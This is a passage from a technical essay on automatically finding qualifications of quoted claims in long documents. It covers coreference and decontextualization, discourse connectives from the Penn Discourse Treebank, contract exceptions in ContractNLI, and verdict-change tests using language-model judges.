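To make sentence 310 searchable, a program finds its referring expressions, chooses what each one refers to, and rewrites the sentence so that it stands alone. It then matches the rewritten sentence with the quoted claim. The rewrite depends on the sentences just before 310. Suppose sentence 308 reads, "Fewer treated patients relapsed in the first six months," and sentence 309 reads, "They also slept better, whatever their age."

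The program first marks "this benefit" as a reference to something earlier. "Older patients" also needs interpreting, because the sentence doesn't give an age. Table 3 suggests it means 65 or over.

"This benefit" in sentence 310 could mean the better sleep in sentence 309 or the fewer relapses in sentence 308. A program that picks the nearest candidate will choose better sleep. But patients of every age slept better, so the benefit that older patients missed must be fewer relapses. This isn't clear from the wording of sentence 310, so the program has to understand sentence 309 to rule out better sleep.

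Inserting the figure from sentence 12 in the rewriting step would be a mistake, because "The 40% reduction was not seen in older patients" could mean that their relapses fell by only 20%, whereas the original sentence means that they did not benefit at all.

The table shows how the correct link and the wrong one each affect the match with sentence 12. It uses the word weights from the previous section and counts "relapses" as "relapse".

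| Step | Correct link | Wrong link |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | "This benefit" | "This benefit" |
| What it refers to | Fewer relapses (sentence 308) | Better sleep (sentence 309) |
| Rewritten sentence | "The benefit of treatment in the first six months, fewer relapses, was not seen in patients aged 65 or over." | "The benefit of treatment for sleep was not seen in patients aged 65 or over." |
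| Words shared with sentence 12 | treatment, relapse | treatment |
| Total weight | 3.0 | 0.7 |

With the correct link, sentence 310's score rises from zero to 3.0, above sentence 15's 2.3. The link reaches back only two sentences. Retrieval covers the remaining 296 sentences back to sentence 12, because the rewritten sentence now resembles it. A program that rewrites sentences this way can therefore work with short links, as long as they are correct.

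If the link is wrong, sentence 310 scores no higher than the other sentences that mention treatment, which make up half the report, and the doctor probably never sees it. The same error produces a false qualification for anyone checking the quotation "They also slept better, whatever their age", because the rewritten sentence seems to contradict it. The doctor could also get a false qualification if a later sentence about sleep read, "This benefit was absent in women," and the program linked it to relapse. The search would then return a warning about women that the trial doesn't support.

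The quoted claim may itself need rewriting. If the excerpt were "It reduced relapse by 40%", the program would first have to identify "it" from the preceding text.

### Accuracy on events and propositions

Most measurements come from shared tasks, competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same data. *The CODI-CRAC 2021 Shared Task on Anaphora, Bridging, and Discourse Deixis* used conversations and received 115 runs from six teams. The 2022 edition used new test conversations.

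The usual measure is the CoNLL score, the average of three F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either is low. One of the three scores counts links, another counts individual expressions, and the third counts whole groups. For the link score, suppose sentences 12, 308 and 310 all refer to the drop in relapse, so that two links are enough to join them. A system that joins only sentences 12 and 308 has found one of the two links and made no false ones, so its recall is 50%, its precision is 100% and its F1 is 67%.

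The best system of 2021 averaged 38.3 out of 100 on discourse deixis. Li and Ng raised this to 48.5 on the same test conversations. They also counted the links their system found at each distance; the percentages are added here.

| Distance back | Links in the data | Links found |
|---|---|---|
| Same utterance | 90 | 40 (44%) |
| One utterance | 209 | 142 (68%) |
| Two utterances | 97 | 45 (46%) |
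| Three to five | 75 | 25 (33%) |
| More than five | 19 | 0 |

The link from sentence 310 goes back two sentences, and Li and Ng's system found fewer than half of the links at that distance. The system would probably have missed this one at an earlier step, because it considers an expression only if the same expression served as discourse deixis somewhere in the training data, and "this benefit" is unlikely to have done so. Its F1 for recognizing discourse deixis was 10.3 for expressions other than "that", "it", "this" and "which".

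This does little harm in conversation, where 93% of such references are pronouns. In two collections of written text the share was 76%, so about a quarter of the references would be phrases like "the move" or "this benefit". Such phrases are harder to recognize from a fixed list, but their nouns give more help in choosing what they refer to. Results from dialogue may therefore overstate how easily references can be found in research reports and understate how easily they can be linked to the right statement.

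In 2022, the best system scored 48.69 on discourse deixis, compared with a best score of 75.04 for references to entities in the same conversations. When the organizers gave the discourse deixis system the expressions to resolve, its score rose to 66.66. Much of the loss therefore occurs in finding those expressions, before the program chooses between sleep and relapse. If it doesn't detect that "this benefit" refers to something, sentence 310 keeps its weight of zero.

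Yu and colleagues also tested bridging, in which an expression refers to something associated with an earlier item but not identical to it. In their example, "the roof" refers to the roof of a hall mentioned earlier. The trial report might contain the sentence "The dose was too low for patients over 90 kilos," which qualifies a claim about the treatment by referring to its dose. The best system's F1 on bridging was 21.04.

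These systems are four or five years old and used much smaller language models than today's. Current models would probably score far higher, but the newer shared tasks measure something else.

### Coreference benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The CRAC shared tasks on multilingual coreference test whether systems can find expressions that refer to the same thing and group them. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best large language model trailed the best specialized system by almost 13 points. A year later the gap was under three points. The table shows some results from *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026), averaged over 27 datasets in 19 languages.

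| System | CoNLL score |
|---|---|
| CorPipe, seven specialized models combined | 77.11 |
| Gemma-3-27B, trained for the task | 74.32 |
| Baseline, a design unchanged for four years | 54.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, given instructions and examples only | 46.19 |

Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026) built the Gemma system described in *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*. They trained the model on all the datasets together, then on each one separately, and had it process each document a few sentences at a time.

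Novák and colleagues take the Haiku result as a sign that instructions and examples aren't enough. That conclusion seems too broad. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and in 2025 both systems that relied on prompting, one of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat that year's baseline. The scoring also rewards following each dataset's rules about what to mark, which a model can hardly learn from three examples. A model could get many of those rules wrong and still identify which benefit sentence 310 refers to.

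The 2026 task includes long documents, which is an advantage for someone checking a quotation. Its organizers define an entity's range as the number of words between its first and last mention. If the trial report averages 25 words a sentence, the range from sentence 12 to sentence 310 is about 7,500 words. Two of the task's literary collections, one French and one Dutch, contain ranges about that long. The organizers left out other collections, such as BookCoref (2025), that mark only the characters in a story.

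CorPipe and the Gemma system kept performing well as the ranges grew. Another system built mainly on Gemma-3-27B did about as well overall, but its score fell by roughly 15 points on the documents with the longest ranges. The two Gemma systems had similar models and training, which suggests that how a system divides up a long document matters a good deal.

However, even the systems whose scores held up may not connect distant mentions. In the French test documents, entities had ranges of up to 4,435 words, leaving out the longest 5%. CorPipe and the Gemma system both produced groups with much shorter ranges, presumably because they had split long chains. Their scores stayed high because a long document also contains many entities with short ranges. Three other systems produced ranges of up to 9,370 words, presumably because they had merged different entities. In a search, splitting a chain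 leads to missed qualifications, and merging two chains leads to false ones. Novák and colleagues tried to design a score for distant entities alone but couldn't find a fair one.

A split chain does less damage if the program rewrites sentences, because sentence 310 then needs only its link to sentence 308. The more serious limitation is that the task scores identity coreference, and only some of its datasets mark references to events or propositions. A score of 77.11 is therefore weak evidence of how often the winning system would resolve "this benefit" correctly.

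### Rewriting sentences to stand alone

In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) defined the third step as a separate task, which is to rewrite a sentence so that a reader can understand it out of context, without changing its meaning. They had annotators do this for sentences from Wikipedia and trained models on the results. Replacing pronouns isn't always enough. Sentence 12 has none, but a reader who sees it alone can't tell which treatment it refers to or over what period relapse fell.

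It is hard to decide how much context to add. One option is to add only what could change a verdict on the claim, but that isn't possible when a program rewrites the document before anyone has quoted from it. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) still describes choosing the necessary context as a challenge, and proposes selecting the relevant content before writing the new sentence. For sentence 310, the selection would include the fewer relapses and the six months but leave out sleep.

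*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks long answers written by language models. Its eight-billion-parameter model receives each sentence with the original question, the two sentences before it and the two after. The model picks out the checkable part, rewrites it to stand alone, notes relations such as cause or negation, and splits the result into separate claims. If the surrounding sentences don't settle what an expression refers to, the model can mark the sentence as one it can't rewrite to stand alone.

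During training, a second language model scored the claims against a checklist. Among other things, the claims had to keep all necessary qualifiers and add nothing the text didn't support, which should discourage mistakes like inserting the 40%. The trained model also got credit when a separate verifier reached the right verdict on its claims.

The verifier's average F1 was 71.75% with the trained model, 2.58 points higher than with the same model given only instructions. Both figures are based on the final verdicts, which also depend on the evidence and the verifier, and which can be correct even when some rewrites are not. Magomere and colleagues also report high human ratings on all their quality criteria, including whether a claim makes sense on its own.

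A window of two sentences would be just enough for sentence 310, but in Li and Ng's test conversations, 19% of the links went back further than two utterances. The share may be lower in written text, where sentences are longer, but a program should still keep the sentences it fails to rewrite. It can retry with a wider window or pass them on unchanged, noting that the reference is unresolved.

### Resolving once, or reading each candidate in context

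A program can resolve references throughout the document and rewrite the text to make them explicit before the search begins, or it can leave the text unchanged and give the judge each candidate statement along with the sentences before it.

A document needs to be rewritten only once, and any number of people can then check any number of quotations against the new version. To rewrite the trial report, a model has to read about 62,500 words, five times the length of the report, if it takes each sentence with two neighbours on either side. The rewritten text also suits small entailment models, which did better with single sentences in the tests by Sahoo and colleagues.

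But a wrong link affects every later search. A judge who receives "The benefit of treatment for sleep was not seen in patients aged 65 or over" has no reason to suspect that the sentence was originally about relapse. Rewriting also makes the important words more common. Adding "relapse" to another 100 sentences of the trial report would reduce the word's weight from 2.3 to 1.2, and sentence 310 would lose part of what it had gained.

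If a judge reads each candidate in context, no link has to be fixed in advance. A judge who sees sentences 308 to 310 together can work out that the benefit isn't sleep, and a capable language model should manage this easily. With ten candidates and four preceding sentences each, the judge reads only about 1,250 words per claim. But sentence 310 has to become a candidate first, and without rewriting, it scores zero against sentence 12. A judge could read every sentence of the report in context, but would then read another 62,500 words for each new claim.

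The two approaches work better together. The program can use the rewritten sentences only for retrieval, then give the judge the original sentence with its preceding text. If a wrong link puts a sentence about sleep on the shortlist for relapse, the judge can reject it. The judge can't correct a wrong link that keeps sentence 310 off the shortlist, because that sentence never reaches the judge. To reduce that risk, the program can store two versions of a sentence whenever the reference is doubtful, one about relapse and one about sleep, and retrieve the original if either version matches the claim. This adds some irrelevant candidates, which the judge can discard.

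## Words that signal concession, contrast and exception

Writers often mark a qualification with a word such as "although", "except" or "unless", as in sentence 15 of the trial report, which begins with "Although". A program can search for these words without using the quoted claim. A discourse parser also identifies which two stretches of text the word connects and how they are related.

### Four relations in the Penn Discourse Treebank

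A discourse relation is the way one stretch of text bears on another. The Penn Discourse Treebank is a collection of Wall Street Journal articles in which annotators marked about 53,600 of these relations. Each relation joins two stretches of text, called its arguments, and has at least one sense, which is the kind of relation it is. A word or phrase that signals the relation, such as "although", is called a connective.

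*The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, by Webber, Prasad and colleagues, defines the senses. The table paraphrases four of these definitions, each with a shortened example from the manual.

| Sense | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison.Concession | One argument raises an expectation that the other denies | The new market rules worked as expected, even though they didn't prevent a plunge. |
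| Comparison.Contrast | The text highlights at least two differences between the arguments | Gold soars when inflation is high. Utility stocks, on the other hand, thrive on disinflation. |
| Expansion.Exception | One argument describes what generally holds, and the other gives instances where it doesn't | Officials declined to comment, except to deny a published report. |
| Contingency.Condition | One argument describes something unrealized that would lead to the other | The government will give up its share as long as shareholders agree. |

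"Unless" has a sense of its own, Contingency.Negative-condition, because the consequence follows if something does not happen.

Annotators had trouble separating concession from contrast, so Webber and colleagues gave them a rule. If the text doesn't highlight two differences, the relation is a concession. If it does, the annotator tries to paraphrase the text with "although" and labels the relation a contrast only if the paraphrase fails. Among concessions and contrasts that had a connective, the share labeled as contrasts fell from about 75% in the previous version of the Treebank to 22% under the new rule. The articles hadn't changed, so a program searching for qualifications should accept both labels.

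### Sentence 15 in a parser

A parser first has to find the connective, which is easy in "Although fewer treated patients relapsed by six months, the difference had disappeared by month twelve." But many words are connectives only some of the time. In the Treebank, "despite" is a connective in "despite reporting earnings", where a clause follows it, but not in "Despite recent declines in yields", where a noun phrase does. A parser that learned this convention would miss "Despite the early benefit, relapse was equally common by month twelve", which would matter to the doctor as much as sentence 15 does.

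The parser then marks the two arguments. In the Treebank, the subordinate clause of a sentence like this one is Arg2, whichever clause comes first. Arg2 is therefore "fewer treated patients relapsed by six months", and Arg1 is "the difference had disappeared by month twelve".

Finally, the parser assigns a sense. Arg2 leads a reader to expect that the treated patients will go on doing better, and Arg1 denies this, so the full label is Comparison.Concession.Arg1-as-denier. About 75% of the roughly 200 "although" clauses that open a sentence in the Treebank have this label. When the clause comes second, over 95% of about 110 cases have the opposite label, Arg2-as-denier. In either order, the later clause usually denies what the earlier one leads the reader to expect.

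This divides sentence 15 into two arguments, one that resembles the quoted claim and one that limits it. A program can therefore compare the claim with each argument separately and, when one matches, return the other as the likely qualification. Unlike a penalty on restatements, this doesn't lower the rank of sentence 15. It doesn't connect sentence 15 to sentence 12, though.

However, the program shouldn't select statements by the direction of the contrast. "The difference had disappeared by month twelve, although fewer treated patients relapsed by six months" emphasizes the early benefit, but the doctor equally needs to know that the difference later disappeared.

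### Connectives with more than one sense

The percentages below come from adding up the lists in the Treebank's appendices, which give every connective with its senses. Where annotators gave "while" a sense of time as well as concession or contrast, the percentages include it under concession or contrast.

| Connective | Occurrences | Concession | Contrast | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| although | 328 | 95% | 5% | under 1% |
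| but | 3,731 | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| however | 491 | 80% | 20% | none |
| while | 803 | 30% | 42% | 28% |

"Although" is nearly always worth checking. "While" is less reliable, because in 163 of its 803 occurrences it only means that two things happened at the same time, as in "Nurses phoned the patients while the trial lasted."

"If" usually introduces a real condition, but in 56 of about 1,150 cases the condition applies to the act of speaking. In one of the manual's examples, "If bringing the message is a crime, I'm guilty of it," the speaker brought the message whether or not doing so is a crime.

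The Treebank contains only 43 labelled exceptions, of which "otherwise" signals 15 and "except" 12. The count is probably low because the arguments are normally clauses or verb phrases, which rules out "every country except Canada". A parser therefore has very few examples to learn from, and exceptions are among the statements that someone checking a quotation most wants to find.

### Relations without a connective

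Annotators also labelled relations that no word signals, by supplying a connective that would fit. In one of the manual's examples, a speaker says that a company had a different approach, then adds, "Their approach didn't work." The annotators supplied "however" and labelled the relation a concession.

By the Treebank's counts, about 4,870 concessions have a connective and 1,504 have none, so a search for connectives would miss nearly a quarter of them. It would also miss roughly 40% of contrasts.

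Other concessions depend on word order, as in "Crude as they were, these early PCs triggered explosive product development". Some use a connective that doesn't itself signal concession. Annotators inferred 45 concessions and 39 contrasts between arguments joined by "and". In one example, an electric company's returns could suffer if it made a higher bid "and" its forecasts didn't come true. The annotators added an implicit "yet", since a company that bids more presumably expects its forecasts to hold.

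Sentence 310, "This benefit was not seen in older patients," has no connective either. An annotator would probably supply "however" between it and sentence 309, "They also slept better, whatever their age." That label would be reasonable, but it would relate sentence 310 to sleep, and the doctor needs to know how it relates to relapse.

### Mostly nearby text

About 45% of the Treebank's relations lie within a single sentence. Relations that link separate sentences without a connective join only neighbouring sentences in the same paragraph, although a supplement to the Treebank covers some that cross paragraphs. Annotators did not compare passages hundreds of sentences apart, so a parser trained on the Treebank won't either.

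A connective can refer to text well before the previous sentence. *Discourse Annotation* (2010), a set of slides, gives an example from an article about the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega. A paragraph begins, "But Mr. Noriega was convinced the Reagan White House wouldn't act against him". "But" refers back to text some distance earlier. On its own, that text could lead a reader to infer that the White House would act, which is the kind of false conclusion a search for qualifications is meant to prevent. The slides list the distance among the example's challenges, along with deciding whether "But" marks concession or contrast.

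Other annotation schemes connect all the parts of a document. In Rhetorical Structure Theory, for instance, small units combine into larger ones until a single tree covers the whole text. A tree for the trial report would contain a path from sentence 12 to sentence 310, but the path might run through a link between two whole sections, with a label such as "elaboration" that applies equally to everything in both.

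### How accurate parsers are

*The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent large comparison of discourse parsers, a competition that used 39 datasets in 16 languages and six annotation schemes. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes the system that did best at labelling relations, lists 14 English datasets in five of those schemes.

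Teams could enter only one model per task, with at most four billion parameters, which is small for a current language model. The table shows the winning systems' results on four English datasets annotated in the Treebank's style. The models had no training examples from the last two.

| Dataset | Finding connectives (F1) | Labelling relations (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Discourse Treebank | 93.8 | 83.5% |
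| GUM, mixed genres | 86.4 | 73.5% |
| TED talks | 78.6 | 69.0% |
| GENTLE, unusual genres | 87.4 | 67.3% |

Accuracy is 16 points lower on GENTLE than on Wall Street Journal articles. The competition's less common genres included medical and legal writing, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to accuracy on a trial report or a contract. The winner averaged 71.2% across all datasets.

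Even these figures make the problem look easier than it is, because systems in the competition received the two arguments of each relation and only had to label it. A parser working on the trial report would first have to decide which clauses go together. The labels were also coarser than the Treebank's, because Braud and colleagues reduced hundreds of labels to 17 to combine the schemes. Concession, contrast and condition kept their own labels, but exception did not, and "unless" fell under the same label as "if", so a perfect score would not show that a system can recognize exceptions.

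The winning system, DeDisCo, is a trimmed version of the language model Qwen3-4B. Its builders fine-tuned it on all the datasets and included the surrounding text and the direction of the relation in each input. Both additions helped noticeably. Another team found that prompting a language model, with or without examples, worked less well than fine-tuning. The competition's size limit excluded the largest models, so the results provide little evidence of how well they would do.

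A capable language model may not need the Treebank's labels, since it could be given sentence 15 and the quoted claim and asked whether one limits the other. A parser is more useful earlier, when a program has to pick a few dozen sentences out of 500 with little computation.

### What a list of cue words can find

Searching for words from a plain list takes even less computation. The program keeps every sentence that contains "although", "but", "however", "except", "unless" or another listed word, without working out what the word connects.

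The Treebank allows a rough estimate of how many sentences that would be. The competition's version has about 1.16 million words and punctuation marks, with roughly four concessions with a connective per thousand. At that rate, the trial report's 12,500 words would contain about 50. Only sentence 15 is known to matter to the doctor, and the other 49 might concern recruitment, side effects or earlier trials. Precision would then be 2%, but 50 sentences are only a tenth of the report, and a judge could read them all.

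The list's recall is a more serious problem. The next table compares a list of connectives with a wider one that also includes negations, "only", "may" and forms of "exclude".

| What the doctor needs | Connectives only | Wider list |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 15 | "although" | "although" |
| Sentence 310 | nothing | "not" |
| Older patients' row of Table 3 | nothing | nothing |
| Note to Table 3 | nothing | "excludes" |

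The seven statements about the 40-tonne bridge in the first section show a similar difference. Only one, "This holds as long as crews clear the drains each autumn", marks its qualification with a connective. Three others contain words on the wider list: the outright denial begins with "No", the weaker span can bear "only" 18 tonnes, and the estimate "may" be too high. Adding "correction" to the list would find the printed correction too. A parser that labelled every relation in the bridge report perfectly would still miss most of the seven, because a statement of fact can qualify a claim on another page without any connecting word.

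A search for the listed words will return many irrelevant sentences, because "not", "only" and "may" are common in any report. A program can narrow the results by combining the list with the retrieval methods described earlier, but it shouldn't discard every sentence that lacks a cue. The negation filter that Sahoo and colleagues used would probably have discarded sentence 15, and a filter that accepted only connectives would discard sentence 310.

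It is safer to give sentences with a cue a higher score. The program should add points instead of multiplying the score, because sentence 310 shares no words with sentence 12, so its score is zero and multiplying wouldn't raise it. Another option is to reserve part of the shortlist for sentences with cues, so that restatements of the 40% can't fill it.

Searching for a list of cue words will miss some qualifications, whatever words are on the list. The row for older patients in Table 3 contains only an age range and some numbers. A sentence such as "Relapse was equally common in both groups among patients over 65" also has no cue word, although it means much the same as sentence 310.

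### Exceptions in confidentiality agreements

Contracts often state a broad rule and then make exceptions to it. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) quotes a clause that requires the recipient to keep confidential information from everyone "except its employees or partners". The rule alone would forbid telling an employee, but the exception allows it.

*ContractNLI* is a collection of 607 non-disclosure agreements. Koreeda and Manning wrote 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination", and had annotators decide whether each agreement implies, contradicts or doesn't mention each one. The agreements are split into spans, each a sentence or list item, and the average agreement in the training data has 78. When an agreement implied or contradicted a hypothesis, the annotators also marked the spans that showed this.

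The task resembles checking a quotation, with the hypothesis in place of the quoted claim. The main difference is that a hypothesis comes from outside the agreement, while a quoted claim comes from the document being searched.

Ranking spans by the words they shared with the hypothesis worked badly. To find 80% of the evidence, a program would have had to accept so many spans that only 5.7% of them, or about one in 18, were relevant. Koreeda and Manning's own system reached a precision of 79.3% with BERT-large, a language model from 2018.

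Their system cuts the agreement into overlapping windows, because BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time and the average agreement has over 2,200. For each window m, the model estimates how likely each span is to be evidence, and it gives a probability to each possible answer. The program then combines the windows:

P(answer) = Σₘ wₘ · Pₘ(answer) / Σₘ wₘ

The weight wₘ is the average probability that a span in window m is evidence, so a window full of likely evidence has more influence than one about, say, the address for notices.

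The system gave the right answer 87.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for always choosing the most common answer to each hypothesis. It was much worse at recognizing contradictions, with an F1 of 0.357, partly because it had trouble finding the evidence. In a separate test that left out the "not mentioned" cases, giving BERT-large the correct spans raised its F1 on contradictions from 0.492 to 0.620, though it still made many mistakes.

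These results may not carry over to new claims, because the same 17 hypotheses appeared in training and testing. When Koreeda and Manning replaced each hypothesis with an arbitrary symbol, BERT-large's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. The model could evidently learn most of what it needed without the wording of the hypotheses. Someone checking a quotation usually has a claim that no system has trained on.

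### When the exception is somewhere else

Koreeda and Manning examined the 61 agreements in the development set to see what made them difficult. In 12% of the pairs of agreement and hypothesis, an exception reversed a general rule within the same span. In 7% of pairs, the exception was in a different span, sometimes pages away. 44% of agreements had at least one such pair, so anyone who quotes general rules from these agreements will run into distant exceptions fairly often.

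The next table shows the system's accuracy with and without such exceptions, split by whether the correct answer is the usual one for that hypothesis or the less common one. It includes only hypotheses that some exception affects and omits "not mentioned" cases.

| Cases | Usual answer correct | Less common answer correct | Share with less common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception in the same span | 91% | 77% | 21% |
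| Exception in the same span | 92% | 40% | 7% |
| No exception in another span | 98% | 72% | 19% |
| Exception in another span | 90% | 0% | 6% |

The apparent complete failure in the last row rests on very few cases. The 61 agreements and 17 hypotheses make 1,037 pairs. Seven percent of those is about 73, and 6% of 73 is four or five. Leaving out the "not mentioned" pairs could make that number even smaller. The drop from 77% to 40% for exceptions in the same span probably rests on at most about nine cases.

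The 90% in the same row is weak evidence that the system notices exceptions. Agreements commonly forbid disclosure and then allow it to employees, so "the recipient may tell its employees" is often true because of an exception. A system that has learned the usual answer can get these cases right without noticing the exception. The system would have to read the agreement to find the less common answers, and it got none of those right.

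Distance alone did little harm to the ranking of evidence. In 28% of pairs, the evidence spans were not next to each other. The system's average precision in ranking spans was 0.94 for these pairs and 0.91 for pairs with continuous evidence. A user reading down the ranking would have needed to read an average of 3.84 spans to find all the evidence when it was scattered, and 3.82 when it was continuous. With less surrounding text in each window, these averages were 4.85 and 4.33, so scattered evidence required slightly more reading. Wider gaps between spans were also weakly correlated with more reading (0.205).

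These results suggest that the system could often find the distant spans but failed to work out their combined meaning. The way it combines windows may be one reason. If the rule is in one window and the exception in another, the model processes them separately, and averaging the two answers doesn't let the exception override the rule. Current language models avoid this obstacle because they can process an entire agreement at once. They would probably score much higher, so the 2021 figures are best read as a description of the problem.

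Koreeda and Manning also expected definitions to lower accuracy. An agreement may allow disclosure only to "Representatives" and define that word elsewhere to include professional advisers, so whether the recipient may tell a third party depends on the definition. The system was correct 93% of the time where the agreement referred to a definition and 91% where it didn't. But these percentages cover only cases where the usual answer was correct. None of the cases with a definition had the less common answer, so the test couldn't show whether the system had used the definition or just given the usual answer.

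### "Notwithstanding", "subject to" and "provided that"

Contracts have their own words for saying which clause wins when two conflict. Suppose an invented agreement contains these clauses:

- Clause 3: "The recipient shall not disclose confidential information to anyone."
- Clause 8: "Subject to clause 12, the recipient may keep one copy of each document."
- Clause 11: "Notwithstanding clause 3, the recipient may disclose confidential information to its auditors."
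- Clause 12: "The recipient shall destroy all copies within 30 days of a written request."

If clause 11 begins "Notwithstanding clause 3", clause 11 prevails over clause 3. If clause 8 is "subject to clause 12", clause 12 prevails over clause 8. A full quotation of clause 8 therefore includes the reference to clause 12, which a program can follow. Clause 3 doesn't mention clause 11, so a person who quotes it could easily believe that its ban is absolute. To find the exception, the program has to search the other clauses for "clause 3", which exact word matching does very well.

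Drafters don't always cite clause numbers. "Notwithstanding anything to the contrary in this agreement" can override any clause, so a program should treat every sentence with that phrase as a candidate and leave a judge to compare its subject with that of the quoted claim. If the quoted claim itself contains "except as this agreement otherwise permits", there may be an exception elsewhere in the agreement, but the phrase doesn't identify where.

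"Provided that" is harder to interpret. In "The recipient may disclose the information to its auditors, provided that they sign this agreement," it introduces a condition. In "The recipient shall return all documents, provided that it may keep one copy for its records," it introduces an exception. Drafters also use it to add a separate duty that doesn't limit the preceding statement. A search can treat all three uses as candidates, but the phrase alone doesn't show how the claim changes.

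Training a parser on the Penn Discourse Treebank would do little to help it recognize "notwithstanding", "subject to" or "provided that". The treebank's manual mentions "notwithstanding" as a possible connective, but the table of connectives and their senses omits all three. A short list written by a lawyer would probably work better.

The list should also include phrases such as "does not include", because some exceptions appear in definitions. If clause 1 of the invented agreement said that "confidential information" does not include anything already public, it would narrow clause 3 without mentioning disclosure or using any of the three legal markers.

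When an exception is in the same sentence as the quoted claim, the program can extend the quotation to the full stop. If someone quotes "The recipient shall return all documents" but omits the exception that follows, comparing the excerpt with the complete sentence is enough to find it.

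## Deciding whether a candidate changes the claim

After a search produces a shortlist, a judge, usually a language model, decides which candidates change how a reader should take the quoted claim. Entailment judgements are poorly suited to this because they give most qualifications the same label as irrelevant text.

### What the label "open" hides

A program that discards every sentence labelled "open" removes irrelevant ones, such as a sentence about which hospitals recruited the patients, but also removes sentence 310, "This benefit was not seen in older patients."

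According to *eTracer* (2026), most methods of matching statements to evidence either check only for support or merge support and contradiction into a single consistency score, so they can't distinguish a statement that the source denies from one that it never mentions. *eTracer* provides 7,905 annotated sentence pairs that separate these cases, but sentence 310 would presumably still count as neither support nor contradiction.

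*Beware of deception* (2023) treats a "neutral" label as a sign of a half-truth, because text that reveals what a half-true political claim hides usually neither implies nor contradicts the claim. That can work when the evidence is a fact-checker's justification, because someone has already selected it for relevance. But in the 500-sentence trial report, nearly every sentence is neutral towards sentence 12, so the label would do little to narrow the search.

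### Judging against the conclusion

The 40% average is still correct even though Table 3 shows no difference for patients aged 65 or over. But the doctor relied only on that average to conclude that the treatment would help a 70-year-old, so that conclusion is no longer supported.

Table 3 doesn't contradict the conclusion, though. With 80 patients in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±13 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. An entailment model that compared the older patients' row with the doctor's conclusion should therefore output "open" again. The judge needs to compare how well the quotation supports the conclusion alone with how well it supports it when read together with the candidate.

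This requires a conclusion to test. The doctor's is known, but people often pass on a quotation without saying what it is meant to show, and a model then has to infer what a reader would conclude from it. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for news previews, each a headline with an image. One model wrote down what a reader would conclude from the preview, then from the full article. It labelled the preview misleading if the difference substantially changed the nature or implications of the event.

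The resulting benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. The table shows how well several versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads text and images, detected the misleading ones when given the full article.

| Version | Misleading previews found | Share of flagged previews that were misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 42% | 89% |
| 8 billion, with step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 69% |
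| 235 billion | 76% | 96% |
| 8 billion, trained on the labels alone | 75% | 91% |
| 8 billion, trained with both interpretations | 88% | 84% |

Training with the two interpretations helped detect more misleading previews but also produced more false alarms, and overall accuracy rose only from 84% to 86%. It is still useful for a search that must not miss qualifications. The percentages probably overstate the accuracy of all the models, because Li and colleagues kept only previews on which Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 agreed, which removed many borderline cases.

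*RCMN* (2026) reports that models could often infer what readers would likely conclude from a message, given the claim and a little context. They were considerably less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information. In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) had existing fact-checking programs also infer what a claim is meant to imply and estimate how much the omitted information matters. This raised F1 on half-true political claims by up to 16 points.

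A wrong guess about the conclusion can still make the model miss a qualification. If the guess were that the doctor only wanted to know whether the treatment works on average, sentence 310 would seem unimportant. When nobody has stated a conclusion, the program should write several plausible ones and test each candidate against all of them.

### The verdict-change test

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* turns the comparison into a procedure. Its authors, Metropolitansky and Larson, wanted to know whether a claim extracted from a longer answer had lost context that mattered. Their test has three steps:

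1. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, or reports that nothing is missing. The long version must imply the short one.
2. A search engine gathers evidence for each version separately.
3. A model decides whether each version's evidence supports it. If the short version has support, the model also checks whether the same evidence supports the long version.

In their example, the short claim is "John Smith supports government regulations." The original sentence was about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search for the short claim might find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, which would make the verdict "false" even though the original sentence was true. The missing context matters because restoring it would change the verdict.

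Metropolitansky and Larson applied the test to claims that four methods had extracted from Bing Chat's answers. They used GPT-4o for the rewriting and judging. The ranges below cover all four methods, with evidence from either Google or Bing.

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing was missing | 10.4–16.3% |
| Both versions had support, and the short version's evidence supported both | 47.6–51.7% |
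| Both had support, but the short version's evidence did not support the long one | 7.0–9.8% |
| Only the short version's evidence supported the long one | 5.3–6.5% |
| The short version had support, but the long one did not | 6.5–8.2% |
| The long version had support, but the short one did not | 4.4–5.9% |
| Neither version had support | 8.4–11.4% |

The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, or roughly one in seven of those with missing context. Most missing context therefore did not change the verdict, and a search that reported all of it would overwhelm the reader.

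Some of the changes have nothing to do with context. The long version implies the short one, so any evidence for the long version also supports the short one. When only the long version had support, either the two searches returned different pages or the model made a mistake. Checking a quotation against one document avoids the problem of different search results, because the judge can use the same text both times.

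For the trial report, the judge first decides whether sentence 12 supports the doctor's conclusion, then decides again with sentence 310 added. The answer changes from a tentative yes to no, so sentence 310 matters. The program should add candidates to the quotation instead of removing them from the full report, because sentence 310 and the older patients' row of Table 3 make the same point. Removing only one of them would leave the verdict unchanged, so neither would seem to matter. Running the test once with all the candidates together is also worthwhile, because several minor ones may jointly overturn a conclusion.

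### What the test misses

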